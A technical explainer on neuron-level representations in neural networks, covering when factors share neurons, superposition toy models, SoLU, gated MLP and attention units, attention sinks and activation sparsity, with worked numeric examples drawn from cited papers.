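*Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) showed that whether two factors share a neuron depends on which combinations of their values occur in the data, not on whether the factors are independent. A mixed neuron needs a large bias only if the data include an input for which both factors push it to its minimum at once. If that combination never occurs, a smaller bias is enough, and mixing the factors can use less energy than giving each its own neuron.

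Three small datasets with two factors, s₁ and s₂, show the difference. In the table, the separate neurons represent s₁ and s₂, and the mixed neurons represent (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and (s₁ − s₂)/√2. Each neuron has the smallest bias that keeps its activation non-negative.

| Values of (s₁, s₂) in the data | Energy of separate neurons | Energy of mixed neurons |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), equally often | 4 | 6 |
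| The same four, but with equal signs 90% of the time | 4 | 6 |
| (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), equally often | 3 | 2 |

In the second dataset, separate neurons are more efficient even though the factors are strongly correlated, because all four combinations of their extreme values occur. Mixing the factors in the same neurons is more efficient in the third dataset, where the factors are uncorrelated but never reach their extremes together.

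Mixing two uncorrelated, zero-centered factors in one neuron uses less energy than separating them when b² < b₁² + b₂², where b is the bias of the mixed neuron and b₁ and b₂ are the biases of the two neurons that could replace it. Dorrell and colleagues' full theorem gives an exact condition for any finite dataset, with an extra term for correlations. It implies that if every combination of the factors' extreme values occurs, each neuron in the lowest-energy solution carries at most one factor. Removing a single data point can change the best solution from separate to mixed.

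The theorem covers linear autoencoders that reconstruct the factors exactly, but ReLU networks behaved similarly in a harder task. Each input was an image with one lit pixel, and the network had to report which region contained the pixel and where in that region it was. With penalties on activations and weights, the hidden layer used separate neurons for the two answers as long as all combinations of answers occurred. When Dorrell and colleagues removed combinations at the corners of the range, many neurons encoded both answers. Correlations that kept the full range caused less mixing, even when they made the two answers equally statistically dependent.

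These theories assume that the layer has at least as many neurons as factors. They do not cover what happens when a network could use more features than it has neurons.

### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case has two features and one number to store them in. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, the network gives the features weights of 1 and −1, so it stores h = x₁ − x₂. To recover the features, it multiplies h by the same two weights and applies ReLU, which gives the outputs ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h).

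| Features (x₁, x₂) | Stored value h | Output with ReLU | Output without ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0) | 0.8 | (0.8, 0) | (0.8, −0.8) |
| (0, 0.5) | −0.5 | (0, 0.5) | (−0.5, 0.5) |
| (0.8, 0.3) | 0.5 | (0.5, 0) | (0.5, −0.5) |
| (0.6, 0.6) | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

When two features share a neuron and only one is active, it produces a spurious negative signal for the other, which is called interference. ReLU sets this signal to zero, so the network recovers both features perfectly. When both are active, they partly cancel out, and if they are equally strong, the network loses both. No activation function could recover them in that case, because the stored value is the same as when neither feature is active.

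A linear network gains nothing from having two features share a neuron. Its best version of this solution uses weights of 0.71 and −0.71, which turn (0.8, 0) into (0.4, −0.4), a squared error of 0.32. If the neuron stores only the first feature, the squared error is 0 when that feature is active at 0.8 and 0.64 when the other feature is active at 0.8. The average is also 0.32.

In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by representing them in overlapping directions. Elhage and colleagues propose that this explains polysemantic neurons, which respond to several apparently unrelated features.

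### Kept, shared or dropped

Whether sharing pays off depends on sparsity, meaning how rarely the features are active, and on importance, meaning how much an error in each feature counts. Suppose that each feature is active with probability p, independently of the other, and that its value is then uniform between 0 and 1. Errors in the second feature count I times as much as errors in the first. With weights of 1 and −1 and no bias, the average error of the shared solution is

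p²(1 + I)/6.

If the network instead stores only the first feature and always outputs the average value of the second, the error is

I(p/3 − p²/4).

The first expression contains p² because sharing causes errors only when both features are active, which is uncommon if each is rare. When the features are equally important and p = 5%, the error is about 0.0008 if they share the neuron and 0.016 if one feature is dropped. If both features are always active, dropping one is better, with an error of 0.083 compared with 0.33 for sharing.

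When the two features are equally important, sharing a neuron is better whenever p is below 4/7, or about 57%. If one feature is ten times as important as the other, sharing is better only when p is below 16%, and above that it is best to drop the less important feature. The switch from one solution to another was abrupt in both Elhage and colleagues' calculations and their trained networks.

The same pattern appeared with five features of different importance in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network stored the two most important at right angles and ignored the rest. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs of opposites and dropped the least important. When each was zero 90% of the time, it stored all five in a pentagon.

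A pentagon also creates positive interference, which ReLU alone does not remove. Neighboring directions are 72 degrees apart, so when one feature is active at 1, each of its two neighbors receives a false signal of cos 72°, or 0.31. The other two features receive −0.81, which ReLU sets to zero. A bias of −0.31 on every output removes the neighbors' false signals too, but it lowers the active feature's output to 0.69. Scaling up the weights and the bias restores that output to 1. The trained networks had both negative biases and larger weights.

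Whether features share a dimension also depends on how often they occur together. In the toy models, features that were often active at the same time usually ended up at right angles, where they did not interfere. Features that were rarely active together often pointed in opposite directions. If two correlated features did not both fit, the network sometimes stored only their sum. Features with unrelated meanings can share a dimension because they seldom appear in the same input.

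### When neurons do the sharing

In these toy models, ReLU acts only on the output. The hidden layer is linear and can be rotated freely, so it makes no sense to ask whether a feature has its own hidden neuron. Elhage and colleagues therefore also trained networks with ReLU in the hidden layer to compute the absolute value of each feature, a task that requires this nonlinearity. Computing the absolute value exactly takes two ReLU neurons per feature.

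One set of networks had 100 features and 40 hidden neurons, enough to compute 20 absolute values exactly. With dense inputs, each neuron represented a single feature. With sparse inputs, neurons represented several features each, and the networks approximated the absolute values of more features than they had neurons. At intermediate sparsity, both kinds of neurons appeared in the same network. The most important features tended to have their own neurons, while other neurons were highly polysemantic.

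Features often shared a neuron unequally. A neuron might have a large incoming weight for one feature and a small one for another, such as 2 and −½, with outgoing weights of ½ and 2 to compensate. The first feature then interferes strongly with the second, but the second hardly interferes with the first. Another neuron can suppress the second output when the interference would cause a large error.

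Many neurons therefore had one primary feature and weaker secondary ones. Nearly all of such a neuron's strongest activations come from its primary feature, so anyone who looks only at those activations would conclude that the neuron represents one thing.

The toy models show that superposition can occur in trained networks, but their features are artificial, known in advance and, in most experiments, independent. Superposition remains a hypothesis for real networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), still lists it among the core hypotheses of research on how neural networks work internally, although other researchers argued in 2026 that most neurons in large models can be understood individually.

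### How much sharing can a layer support?

In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) calculated how many features can be active at once before interference becomes too strong. They simplified the toy model so that each feature is either 0 or 1 and the network only has to identify which features are active. The network stores n features in d dimensions and applies a ReLU with a suitable bias at the output.

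When n features share d dimensions and their directions overlap little, the network can almost always identify a randomly chosen set of active features if the set contains at most on the order of d/log n features. To identify every possible combination, it is limited to about √d active features, even when the directions are spread out as evenly as possible. For a million features in 10,000 dimensions, these expressions are about 720 and 100, but they leave out constant factors, so the actual limits may differ considerably. A network could therefore handle typical inputs well and still fail on rare combinations of features.

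Networks can use shared neurons to compute as well as to store features. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies a layer that must report whether both features are present in every possible pair. If each feature is 0 or 1, one neuron can check one pair by computing ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), but using a separate neuron for each pair would require 499,500 neurons for 1,000 features.

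An alternative is to connect each neuron to a random subset of the features, so that it activates only if at least two of them are present. A later layer checks for a particular pair by averaging the neurons whose subsets contain both features. If few features are present at once, other pairs rarely activate many of these neurons, and the average is close to the correct answer. For a fixed number of active features and a fixed permitted error, the number of neurons needed grows more slowly than the number of features, even though the number of pairs grows with its square. Sufficiently wide layers with random weights also contain this information, so training may not have to build the arrangement from scratch. However, the result describes very large layers and does not show that trained networks use this method.

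In such a layer, no neuron has a simple meaning, and the weights are also hard to interpret. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) describes weights that result from interference as a central obstacle to explaining how a model behaves in general, rather than on one example.

### An activation function designed for readable neurons

Researchers can look for shared directions after training, for example with sparse autoencoders. They can also try to discourage sharing before training starts. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, did the latter by replacing GELU in language models with a function they call SoLU:

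SoLU(z)ᵢ = zᵢ · exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The fraction is the softmax function, which turns the pre-activations of the whole layer into positive shares that add up to 1. A neuron's output therefore depends on the other neurons' pre-activations as well as its own, and neurons with large pre-activations suppress the rest. For example, pre-activations of (4, 1, 4, 1) give outputs of approximately (1.9, 0.02, 1.9, 0.02).

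SoLU also weakens a signal more when it is spread across neurons. The vectors (2, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) both have length 2. SoLU turns them into (1.42, 0, 0, 0) and (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), so the concentrated signal keeps 71% of its length and the spread-out one only 25%. A feature that uses a single neuron thus has an advantage over one that uses many.

On its own, SoLU made neurons appear much easier to interpret, but the models predicted text only about as well as ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller. Adding layer normalization after SoLU removed almost all of this loss. With it, models of up to about 50 billion parameters performed as well as ordinary models within 5% of their size.

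To test the neurons, some of the researchers looked at text passages that activated each one strongly. They spent one or two minutes per neuron and did not know which model it came from. They marked a neuron as interpretable if a single rule or category explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. They examined 60 neurons from each model:

| Models | Interpretable with the usual function | Interpretable with SoLU |
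|---|---|---|
| 1 to 40 layers | about 35% | about 60% |
| 64 layers | 33% | 42% |

The researchers did not know why the gain was smaller in the largest model. They suggest that its neurons may have represented more sophisticated concepts, which are harder to recognize in a minute or two. The extra normalization also contributed to the improvement, along with SoLU. A 16-layer model with the normalization but without SoLU scored about halfway between the other two versions.

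The normalization also complicates the result because it undoes any overall scaling of a layer's activations. If SoLU shrinks a spread-out signal and no stronger signal is present, normalization makes it large again. SoLU's denominator cancels out for the same reason, so SoLU followed by normalization is equivalent to applying z·exp(z) to each neuron and then normalizing. The denominator therefore changes the activations researchers see before normalization, but not what later layers receive.

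Elhage and colleagues found signs that the models used this route. They sorted around a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". Among weak activations, unrelated examples were much more common after normalization than before it. This check was informal, covered only one neuron, and was not blinded. But it fits the finding that the models recovered their performance once they could again use features spread across neurons. SoLU seems to have made some features easier to read while hiding others in small activations.

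The researchers also became more pessimistic about their measure later. Strong activations reveal little about what else a neuron represents, especially if the activation function was designed to make those activations clean. The increase from 35% to 60% therefore shows that more neurons had a plausible main meaning, but those neurons may also have represented other things.

### Other functions in the toy model

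The amount of superposition should also depend on the activation function, because some functions remove more interference than others. With tanh at the output of the two-feature example, an input of (0.8, 0) would give (0.66, −0.66), so the false signal would remain. GELU would reduce the false signal from −0.8 to −0.17.

An informal online write-up describes replacing ReLU in the toy model with 26 other functions. Tanh showed very limited superposition, as this reasoning suggests, while ReLU6 (ReLU with a ceiling of 6) and squared ReLU behaved much like ReLU. The amount of superposition varied widely between functions, but the final errors differed little. The experiment began without a hypothesis, and some results are doubtful. Sigmoid produced an odd pattern that may have come from a bug, and the write-up describes GELU as showing less superposition than ReLU in one place and as one of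 the functions with the most in another.

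## How do gated units in language models control what passes?

A gated unit multiplies two weighted sums of the same input, whereas a ReLU or GELU neuron computes only one. In 2016, Dauphin and colleagues introduced the gated linear unit (GLU), which applies a sigmoid to one of the sums before multiplying them. In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), Shazeer put gated units into the MLP layers of a transformer and tried other functions in place of the sigmoid, including SiLU, which gives the version called SwiGLU.

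A SwiGLU neuron has three weight vectors. Let x be the residual stream after normalization. The gate weights give the gate value g = w_gate·x, and the up weights, also called linear input weights, give the up value u = w_up·x. The activation is

a = SiLU(g) · u,

and the layer adds a times the output weights, w_out, to the residual stream. ReGLU and GEGLU work the same way with ReLU or GELU on the gate. Since an ordinary neuron has only two weight vectors, Shazeer reduced the number of neurons per layer from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep the total number of weights the same.

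### Four combinations of signs

SiLU turns a gate value of 2 into 1.76 and a gate value of −2 into −0.24. With up values of 3 and −3, there are four cases:

| Gate value | Up value | Activation | Effect on the residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5.28 | adds 5.28 w_out |
| 2 | −3 | −5.28 | subtracts 5.28 w_out |
| −2 | 3 | −0.72 | subtracts 0.72 w_out |
| −2 | −3 | 0.72 | adds 0.72 w_out |

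When the gate is open, the up value decides whether the neuron adds its output direction or subtracts it, whereas a ReLU neuron can only add. When the gate is closed, about a seventh as much still gets through, with the opposite sign, and this leak shrinks as the gate value becomes more negative. The unit's activation therefore has a sign as well as a size, so "on" and "off" no longer describe it. The activation can be near zero because the gate is firmly closed, because the gate value is close to zero, or because the up value is close to zero.

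Gradients also pass through both factors. The slope of the unit's activation with respect to the up value u is SiLU(g), and its slope with respect to the gate value g is u times the slope of SiLU at g. These slopes are 1.76 and 3.27 in the first row of the table, and −0.24 and −0.27 in the third, so a closed unit can still learn, but slowly. If the up value is zero, the gate weights get no gradient from that input, even when the gate is wide open.

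Trained models make use of the leak in smooth activation curves. In *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025), researchers zeroed only the negative pre-activations of a select group of neurons in language models with GELU or SiLU. Scores on grammar tests dropped sharply, while other tasks suffered less. As a control, they disabled many more neurons of other kinds, enough to damage overall prediction equally. This largely spared grammar and hurt other benchmarks more.

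### What a neuron reads and what it writes

The gate and up weights determine which directions in the residual stream a neuron responds to, and the output weights determine which direction the neuron changes. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, sorted neurons into six classes by the angles between these vectors. They counted two vectors as aligned if their cosine similarity was above 0.5 or below −0.5. The sign of the similarity makes no difference when one of the vectors is the gate weights, because reversing both the up and output weights leaves the neuron's behavior unchanged.

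| Up and output weights | Gate weights aligned with output weights | Gate weights not aligned with output weights |
|---|---|---|
| Point the same way | Enrichment | Conditional enrichment |
| Point in opposite ways | Depletion | Conditional depletion |
| Not aligned | Proportional change | Orthogonal output |

Suppose one direction in the residual stream stands for "the next word is *review*" and another for "the next word is a verb". A conditional enrichment neuron might have its up and output weights along the *review* direction and its gate weights along the verb direction. When the verb direction is present, the neuron strengthens the existing *review* signal, adding to *review* if the stream points that way and subtracting from it if the stream points the opposite way. A conditional depletion neuron makes the opposite change, which weakens the signal. If the gate value is slightly negative,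 the leak gives each neuron a weak version of the other's effect.

A proportional change neuron would have its gate and output weights along the *review* direction and its up weights along the verb direction. When *review* is present, the neuron adds or subtracts *review* in proportion to how strongly the model predicts a verb. An orthogonal output neuron writes to a direction that it does not read.

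Gerstner and Schütze applied this scheme to 12 models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families. In Llama-3.2-3B, about 25% of neurons wrote to a direction they also read, and in layers 7 to 11, 50% did. More than 80% of these were conditional enrichment neurons, which dominated the early-middle layers of every model. In the last few layers, the neurons that wrote to their own input directions were often depletion or proportional change neurons. The median cosine similarity between up and output weights was positive in the early layers of all 12 models and negative at the end. Earlier work on GPT-2, which uses GELU without a separate gate, had found depletion neurons mostly in the earlier layers. Gating may explain this difference, but the models also differ in size and training data.

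In most neurons, the gate and up weights were nearly at right angles, so these neurons respond to two directions. Both directions can still belong to one concept. For example, if the gate weights are (1, 0), the up weights are (0, 1) and a concept lies along (1, 1), each weight vector has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the concept. This neuron gives a strong positive response in only a quarter of the plane, while a neuron with both weight vectors at (1, 0) would respond strongly across half of it. Gerstner and Schütze call this "double checking" and suggest that it makes detection more precise.

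The classes describe geometry, and the cosine similarities were rarely close to 1, so "enrichment" can mean adding something related, such as Dublin when the stream contains Ireland. Gerstner and Schütze suspect that the early neurons collect facts about a subject and the late ones remove information that isn't needed to predict the next word, but they ran no ablations to test this.

### Why does multiplying help?

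Shazeer trained 12-layer encoder-decoder models to fill in missing stretches of text. The table shows their log-perplexity, a measure of prediction error, on new text after 524,288 training steps.

| Function | Ordinary layer | Gated layer |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.677 | 1.645 |
| GELU | 1.679 | 1.633 |
| SiLU | 1.683 | 1.636 |
| Sigmoid | not tested | 1.663 |
| None | not tested | 1.648 |

Each figure comes from a single full-length run. Shazeer repeated shorter runs four times, with standard deviations of 0.003 to 0.010. The gap between gated and ordinary layers is therefore probably real, but the order of GELU and SiLU among the gated layers is uncertain. A gated layer with no activation function, called a bilinear layer, still beat every ordinary layer, so most of the gain must come from the multiplication and less from the gate's activation function. Shazeer offered no explanation for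 the gain.

In *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers*, Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trace the gain to faster training. A weight update that corrects the output for one example also shifts the output for another, by an amount that depends on the dot product of the two examples' gradients. The neural tangent kernel is the matrix of these dot products for all pairs of training examples. Its condition number κ is its largest eigenvalue divided by its smallest. In the worst case, each step of gradient descent removes only a fraction 1/κ of the remaining error, so a smaller κ allows faster training.

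Lyu and colleagues showed that in wide two-layer networks with random weights, a gate multiplies the similarity of two examples' gradients by the similarity of their inputs. If both similarities are 0.5, the gate lowers the gradient similarity to 0.25. If those two examples are the whole training set and their gradients have equal length, κ, the condition number of the gradients' Gram matrix, falls from 3 to 1.7. For n random inputs with d components each, where n > d + 1, κ is on the order of n/d with ReLU and n/d² with ReGLU.

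The theory also predicts that the ordinary network starts faster and the gated one then overtakes it, because the ordinary kernel has a larger top eigenvalue but a smaller bottom one. Lyu and colleagues observed this crossover in two-layer networks on random data and on MNIST. Gates also lowered the condition number in an image transformer and in GPT-2. But at the same training loss, gated and ordinary models had about the same gap between training and test loss. Gating therefore seems to help a model fit its data sooner without changing how well it generalizes from a given fit. The theory covers networks so wide that their hidden features hardly change during training, so it can't show whether gated units learn different features.

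In *Divine Benevolence is an x²*, Queiruga offers a second explanation, based on what a gated layer can express. When a network multiplies two sums of the same input, the result includes a squared term. In reconstructing a function of one variable, the error of gated networks falls with the cube of the number of parameters, compared with the square for ordinary MLPs, so doubling the parameters divides the error by eight instead of four. These rates may not carry over to language, which has far more than one dimension.

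SwiGLU and squared ReLU both have a squared term, so that term alone does not explain SwiGLU's lead. For any z, max(0, z)² equals ReLU(z) times z, so a squared-ReLU neuron is a ReGLU neuron with identical gate and up weights. In *Training nGPT*, SwiGLU had a lower loss than squared ReLU at all six model sizes, with the same number of parameters. Its advantage on validation data was 0.38% at 1 billion parameters, 0.94% at 14 billion and 0.82% at 30 billion, where repeated training data had begun to hurt generalization. The second weight vector is the most likely reason for the lead, but the two layers also apply different activation functions to the gate.

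### Does the gate have to stay open?

SiLU keeps rising as the gate value grows, so a strongly positive gate can amplify the up value without limit. Ge, Yang and Nie (2026), in *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?*, tested whether language models need this by training them with a gate that closes again. Their MemGLU replaces SiLU(g) with

c₀ · tanh(g) / cosh(g),

where c₀ is a constant that matches the initial size of SwiGLU's gate outputs. Leaving c₀ aside, this function peaks at 0.5 for a gate value of 0.88 and falls to 0.26 at 2 and 0.013 at 5. Negative gate values give the same numbers with a minus sign. Gate values of 2 and −2 thus let through equal amounts, whereas with SiLU one lets through seven times as much as the other.

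Ge and colleagues trained MemGLU and SwiGLU models in pairs with the same starting weights and data order, using three pairs at each of two sizes. MemGLU's final loss was 0.11% lower than SwiGLU's with 9 million parameters and 0.12% higher with 30 million. At each size, the difference was in the same direction in all three pairs.

They then altered the positive side of the gate in the finished SwiGLU models, without retraining. The table shows how much the loss rose.

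| Change to large positive gate outputs | 9 million parameters | 30 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Capped | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Smoothly reduced | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Removed | 0.40 | 0.96 |

The intact 30-million-parameter model had a loss of 3.55. Only 5% of its gate values were above 0.88, but they accounted for 55% of the total squared activation. In the MemGLU model, 4% of gate values were above 0.88, and they accounted for under 9% of the total.

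The trained SwiGLU models depended heavily on the open end of the curve, yet models trained without it performed about as well. An ablation shows what one trained network uses, but a network trained under other conditions might do the same job differently. These are very small models, though, and the 9-million-parameter ones, with a loss of about 5.7, had learned little. SwiGLU's lead over squared ReLU was also smallest in the smallest model, so a tie at 30 million parameters is weak evidence about a model a thousand times larger.

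### Keeping extreme values in check

Because the activation function has no upper limit, a gated neuron's activation can become very large. If the neuron's gate and up weights point the same way, its activation grows with the square of its input, so gate and up values of 10 give 100, and values of 20 give 400. According to *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026), long training with weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, pushes the two vectors into alignment. The resulting spikes often exceed the range of 4-bit number formats and can make training diverge. Gerstner and Schütze found that most gate and up weights are nearly at right angles, so a minority of neurons is probably responsible. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on a language model with 11 billion active parameters, describes a similarly local problem, in which certain frequent pairs of tokens trigger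 enormous activations in particular subnetworks. The model's developers preferred to clip the activations instead of the weights, because normal activations seldom reach the limit.

Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *PowLU*, designed a curve that slows down smoothly. For positive gate values, their gate is

g^(3/(√g + 1)) · σ(g),

and for negative ones it is SiLU. At a gate value of 10 it gives 5.3, and at 100 it gives 3.5, where SiLU gives almost exactly 10 and 100. In models with 124 billion parameters, PowLU scored higher than SwiGLU on 12 of 17 benchmarks, often by little.

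In an 8-bit training run, SwiGLU produced sudden jumps in the loss after about 76,200 steps. Clipping SwiGLU only delayed the jumps, while PowLU had none. However, Jiang and colleagues switched to clipped SwiGLU and to PowLU partway through training, and SwiGLU in 16-bit arithmetic was also stable and reached a lower loss. PowLU's main benefit is therefore in low-precision training.

Large values may also be useful. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) reports that training diverged early when values in the residual stream itself were capped at 100 or lower. Normalization divides a vector by its overall size, so one huge entry shrinks all the others. The paper argues that transformers need a few very large entries to rescale the rest in this way.

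### Gates on attention

An attention layer consists of several heads. For each token i, a head uses softmax to give every token j up to and including i a weight aᵢⱼ. The head then averages the tokens' value vectors, W_V xⱼ, with these weights, and an output matrix W_O maps the average back to the residual stream. The result is

W_O Σⱼ aᵢⱼ W_V xⱼ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ (W_O W_V) xⱼ.

Once the weights are set, nothing non-linear stands between W_V and W_O, so they collapse into a single matrix, just as two linear layers do. Its rank is at most the length of the head's value vectors, which was 128 in the models of Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*. They inserted a sigmoid gate between the two matrices:

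W_O [σ(W_θ xᵢ) ⊙ Σⱼ aᵢⱼ W_V xⱼ],

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries and W_θ holds the gate's weights. The gate depends on the current token, xᵢ, and scales each of the 128 numbers separately.

Qiu and colleagues compared more than 30 variants. The main tests used models with 15 billion parameters, of which each token uses 2.54 billion, trained on 400 billion tokens. The gate lowered perplexity from 6.026 to 5.761. Adding attention heads with a similar number of extra parameters lowered it only to 5.953. Placing the gate after W_O, where it no longer separates the two matrices, lowered it only to 6.017, which supports the argument about non-linearity. Normalizing each head's output, which is also non-linear but adds almost no parameters, lowered it to 5.847.

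Non-linearity is only part of the explanation, because the gates also stayed mostly closed. Their average value was 0.116, and many were close to 0. A sigmoid never reaches 0 exactly, so the gate weakens a head's signal without destroying it. Qiu and colleagues also tried confining the gate to values between 0.5 and 1, which keeps the non-linearity but prevents the gate from closing. Perplexity rose to 5.900.

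Closing the gate also changed which tokens the heads attended to. In many language models, the first token receives a large share of attention whatever it is, a pattern called an attention sink. A head's attention weights must add up to 1 even when no token is relevant, but the first token's value vector is usually close to zero, so weight placed there adds almost nothing to the output. If a head puts 90% of its weight on the first token, the rest of the text contributes only 10% of what it otherwise would.

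A sink therefore already works as a gate. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) writes this gate as 1 − aᵢ₀, where aᵢ₀ is the weight on the first token, and shows that it is a sigmoid of the attention scores. Some models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, instead give each head a learned number that takes up part of the softmax total. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that this has exactly the same effect as multiplying the ordinary attention weights by a sigmoid gate.

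An explicit gate lets an attention head reduce its output directly. Qiu and colleagues measured how much each type of gate reduced the attention sink. The table also gives the largest value in the hidden states, averaged over layers.

| Gate | Average gate value | Attention on first token | Largest value | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 |
| One per number in each head | 0.116 | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 |
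| One per head | 0.172 | 7.3% | 98 | 5.792 |
| Same gates for all heads | 0.271 | 30.1% | 286 | 5.801 |
| On the value vectors | 0.221 | 29.7% | 125 | 5.820 |
| Independent of the input | 0.335 | 36.4% | 471 | 5.917 |
| Confined to 0.5–1 | 0.653 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.900 |

The attention sink almost vanished only when each head had its own gate and that gate depended on the current token. A single gate per head, which added only 1.6 million parameters, gave most of the improvement, so turning whole heads down matters more than selecting numbers within them. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports the same pattern in separate experiments, where gates computed from the current hidden state eliminated sinks but fixed gates and gates based only on a token's position or identity did not. Gating the value vectors removed most of the extreme values but left a sizable sink, so sinks do not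 require extreme values.

The gates also made training more stable. In a 48-layer model with 1.7 billion parameters, the ordinary version diverged at a learning rate of 0.008, while the gated version trained normally and did slightly better than at a lower rate. Qiu and colleagues suggest that smaller extreme values reduce rounding errors in 16-bit arithmetic.

Removing the sink made little difference for texts of the length used in training. On RULER, a test of long-context abilities, models trained on texts of up to 32,000 tokens scored 79.8 with gates and 79.5 without. Qiu and colleagues then stretched the models' position encoding to cover 128,000 tokens without further training. At that length, the models with gates scored 58.8 and those without scored 31.7. The researchers suspect that the sink depends on a balance of attention scores that the stretching upsets, but they have no theory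 to explain it.

Qwen3.5 uses these gates in its full-attention layers, a quarter of the total, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026). The other layers use a form of attention that needs less computation and has no softmax. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) notes that Qiu and colleagues did not test such mixed models or contexts beyond 128,000 tokens.

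## How many neurons are active at once, and does the activation function decide it?

For any one token, most neurons in a language model's MLP layers contribute little or nothing to the output. Activation sparsity is the share of neurons whose activation is zero, or near zero, for a given input. In recent ReLU models, 80% to 95% of activations are exactly zero, while SiLU models have almost no exact zeros. But removing the half of a SiLU model's activations closest to zero often barely reduces accuracy, so counting only exact zeros exaggerates the difference in sparsity.

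### Exact zeros and small values

Suppose four neurons have pre-activations of 3, −0.5, −4 and −8. ReLU turns these into 3, 0, 0 and 0. SiLU turns them into 2.86, −0.19, −0.07 and −0.003, none of which is zero. The sparsity of the SiLU layer therefore depends on the threshold:

| A neuron counts as inactive if its activation is | ReLU | SiLU |
|---|---|---|
| exactly 0 | 75% | 0% |
| smaller than 0.01 | 75% | 25% |
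| smaller than 0.1 | 75% | 50% |
| smaller than 0.2 | 75% | 75% |

The number of neurons counted as active under a fixed threshold also depends on the scale of the weights. Doubling a gated unit's up weights and halving its output weights leaves the layer's output unchanged, but it doubles the unit's activation, which can put it above the threshold. Activations that are exactly zero stay zero under any such rescaling.

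A program can skip a neuron whose output is exactly zero without changing the result. Skipping one whose output is −0.07 changes the result slightly, and thousands of such changes can add up. Tasou and colleagues call the effect of GELU and SiLU "graded sparsity" because these functions weaken signals that ReLU would remove.

### ReLU and SiLU compared

Researchers found many zero activations in older ReLU networks, fully connected and convolutional, before they looked for them in transformers. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski et al., 2025) traces the transformer finding to reports from 2021 and 2023 that ordinary training leaves many MLP activations at zero, although nothing in the training objective encourages this. The 2023 report called the pattern the "lazy neuron phenomenon". By then, most new language models used SiLU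 or GELU. *ReLU Strikes Back* (Mirzadeh et al.) proposed returning to ReLU so that computers could skip the inactive neurons.

*Stochastic activations* (Lomeli, Douze and colleagues, 2025) compared the two functions in gated models with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on 47 billion tokens of mostly English text and code. Each MLP layer had 8,960 neurons. The table shows the share of gate outputs that were exactly zero and the prediction error on new text.

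| Function during training | Function afterward | Exact zeros | Loss on new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiLU | SiLU | 0.0002% | 2.122 |
| ReLU | ReLU | 94.8% | 2.161 |
| SiLU, then ReLU for the last 5% | ReLU | 79.9% | not given |
| Random mix, then ReLU for the last 5% | ReLU | 88.5% | 2.138 |

In the random mix, each negative pre-activation went through SiLU with 30% probability and through ReLU otherwise. This prepared the model for ReLU while still letting some gradient through. A late switch from SiLU alone also restored most of the zeros, but the model was no better than one trained with ReLU from the start.

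Lomeli and colleagues also tested two hybrids of SiLU and ReLU. One used SiLU's curve for negative pre-activations and ReLU's straight line for positive ones. Its loss was 2.124, almost the same as SiLU's. The opposite combination had a loss of 2.151, much closer to ReLU's. The same pattern appeared in models with 3 billion parameters. The flat half of ReLU, which produces the zeros, therefore also causes most of the gap in loss between ReLU and SiLU, probably because it blocks gradients.

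In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison using gated models with 1.5 billion parameters and 5,632 neurons per layer, trained on 30 billion tokens of web text. A third model used ReLU and a penalty on the average size of the activations, so during training a neuron had to improve the predictions enough to offset the penalty for being active.

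| Model | Nonzero activations per layer | Cross-entropy | Average task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiLU | 5,632 | 2.240 | 47.1% |
| ReLU | 911 | 2.255 | 46.4% |
| ReLU with penalty | 29 | 2.297 | 46.2% |

Cetin and colleagues call the cross-entropy of the first two models equivalent, although SiLU's was 0.7% lower. The penalty cut the number of active neurons by 97% and raised cross-entropy by about 2%.

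Both studies trained gated ReLU models of about the same size, but about 5% of neurons were active in one and 16% in the other. The models differed in width, training data and other settings, any of which could explain the gap. ReLU makes exact zeros possible, but it does not determine how many there are. With random weights and no biases, about half of a ReLU layer's pre-activations would be negative and become zero, and the rest of the sparsity comes from training.

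### How many weak activations can a model lose?

Counting zeros is almost useless for SiLU models, so Szatkowski and colleagues measured how many activations they could remove. Their rule keeps the fewest activations whose sizes add up to at least a chosen share of the layer's total and sets the rest to zero. In the four-neuron SiLU example, the sizes add up to 3.12. Keeping 90% of that total requires only the largest activation, which gives a sparsity of 75%. Keeping 95% requires the two largest, which lowers the sparsity to 50%.

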